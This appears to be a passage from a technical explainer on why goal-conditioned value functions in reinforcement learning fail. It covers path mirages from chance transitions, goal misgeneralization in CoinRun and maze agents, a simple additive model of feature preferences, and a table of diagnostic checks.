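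Chance transitions can inflate values even when the goal is connected. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to a state near the goal worth 0.9 one time in three, and otherwise to a dead end worth 0. The teleporter is worth 0.3 on average, so a safe eight-step route worth 0.43 is better. But if GCIVL's loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the teleporter's learned value is 0.74, and the agent will choose it. More data won't correct this error, because the loss gives too much weight to the lucky outcome.

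Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call this a path mirage in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner builds a graph around places where recorded futures diverge. It evaluates each move by all the places that might follow, and avoids the move if any of them has no route to the goal. They report the largest improvements on long tasks with random outcomes. In an ordinary large maze, the method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 93% for an earlier graph-based planner. This caution could also hurt performance if every route to the goal carries some risk.

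### The wrong feature

A value function can also be accurate in training for the wrong reason. The clearest experiments use agents with no goal input, which see only a picture of the scene and must learn from rewards what to aim for. These experiments are indirect evidence about goal-conditioned functions, which receive the goal explicitly. A goal-conditioned function faces a similar ambiguity if another feature always accompanies the goal in training, or if there is only one training goal, as in Bechtle and colleagues' point-mass experiment.

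Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a ProcGen game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

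Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic and the actor separately. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's value was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. If the actor were also seeking the wall, it should have stopped there, but the agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

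In training, the coin, the wall and the rightward direction all led to the same place, so the actor and critic could learn to rely on different cues. Correcting the critic alone might therefore not correct an existing actor. But the frozen critic's preference for the wall would directly affect a new policy trained with it.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often, and a higher percentage helped further. But a small amount of variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. The designer also has to know which features to separate.

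It's hard to predict which feature an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment.

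Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object, and 96 trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest.

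Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature became stronger and the preference for the new feature developed less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained on the red cross alone.

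Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object adjusts those features until the sum reaches a fixed total. If the total is 2, and all features start at zero and learn equally fast, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
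| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only the missing 1 and splits it between the two features. Diamonds keep their value because the second stage contains none.

The full model lets features learn at different speeds and affect one another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, some of which were trained with a second, unrewarded object. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that considered only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier goals mattered. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, so including the earlier stages improved predictions much more than including their order did.

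The model could help a designer anticipate a wrong preference, but Brown and Young tested it only on mazes, with one algorithm, one type of network and one random seed per agent. They measured the policies' choices and did not examine the critics separately, so the actor and critic may have differed here too.

### Telling the causes apart

None of these studies compared all the causes on one agent, but their tests can be combined into a set of checks:

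| Check | Telling result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Test the training goals as well | They fail too | Poor training or changed dynamics |
| Start the agent one step from the goal | It doesn't enter | Wrong values at or beside the goal |
| Lengthen the planner's horizon | The agent stops stalling | A shallow false peak |
| Build long-range values from short links | Distant goals become reachable | Errors in long-range values |
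| Trace recorded steps from where the agent stalls | None lead to the goal, but the value is high | An unconnected state and goal |
| Repeat the same trial many times | The average return is far below the predicted value | Values inflated by lucky outcomes |
| Change only the goal input | The action hardly changes | Lost sensitivity to the goal |
| Move the target but keep the scene | The agent goes to the old place | The wrong feature |

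Evaluation should start with the training goals, because failure on them is weak evidence about generalisation. DDPG's critic, for example, failed on its training goals with the Kuka arm. Bechtle and colleagues reported only the final errors for that arm, so their results don't show whether it stalled, overshot or settled in the wrong pose.

Two causes can also produce the same symptom. An inflated value at a dead end creates a false peak, and a longer planning horizon may get the agent past it without correcting the value. Tracing the recorded steps is therefore useful even when planning seems to have solved the problem. In continuous environments, recordings rarely contain exactly the same state twice, so the trace has to treat states within a certain distance of each other as connected. If that distance exceeds a wall's thickness, the trace will show a route that doesn't exist.

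Planning checks depend on the dynamics model as well as the critic. If the planner fails, the model can be checked first by replaying recorded actions through it and comparing the predicted states with the real ones. If the model is accurate, the critic is the next thing to check. If the planner succeeds but the actor fails, the critic may still have a false local maximum that the planner escapes by looking several steps ahead. Planning only one step ahead tests for this. If the planner still succeeds where the actor fails, the values are good enough to follow, but the actor has not learned to follow them.
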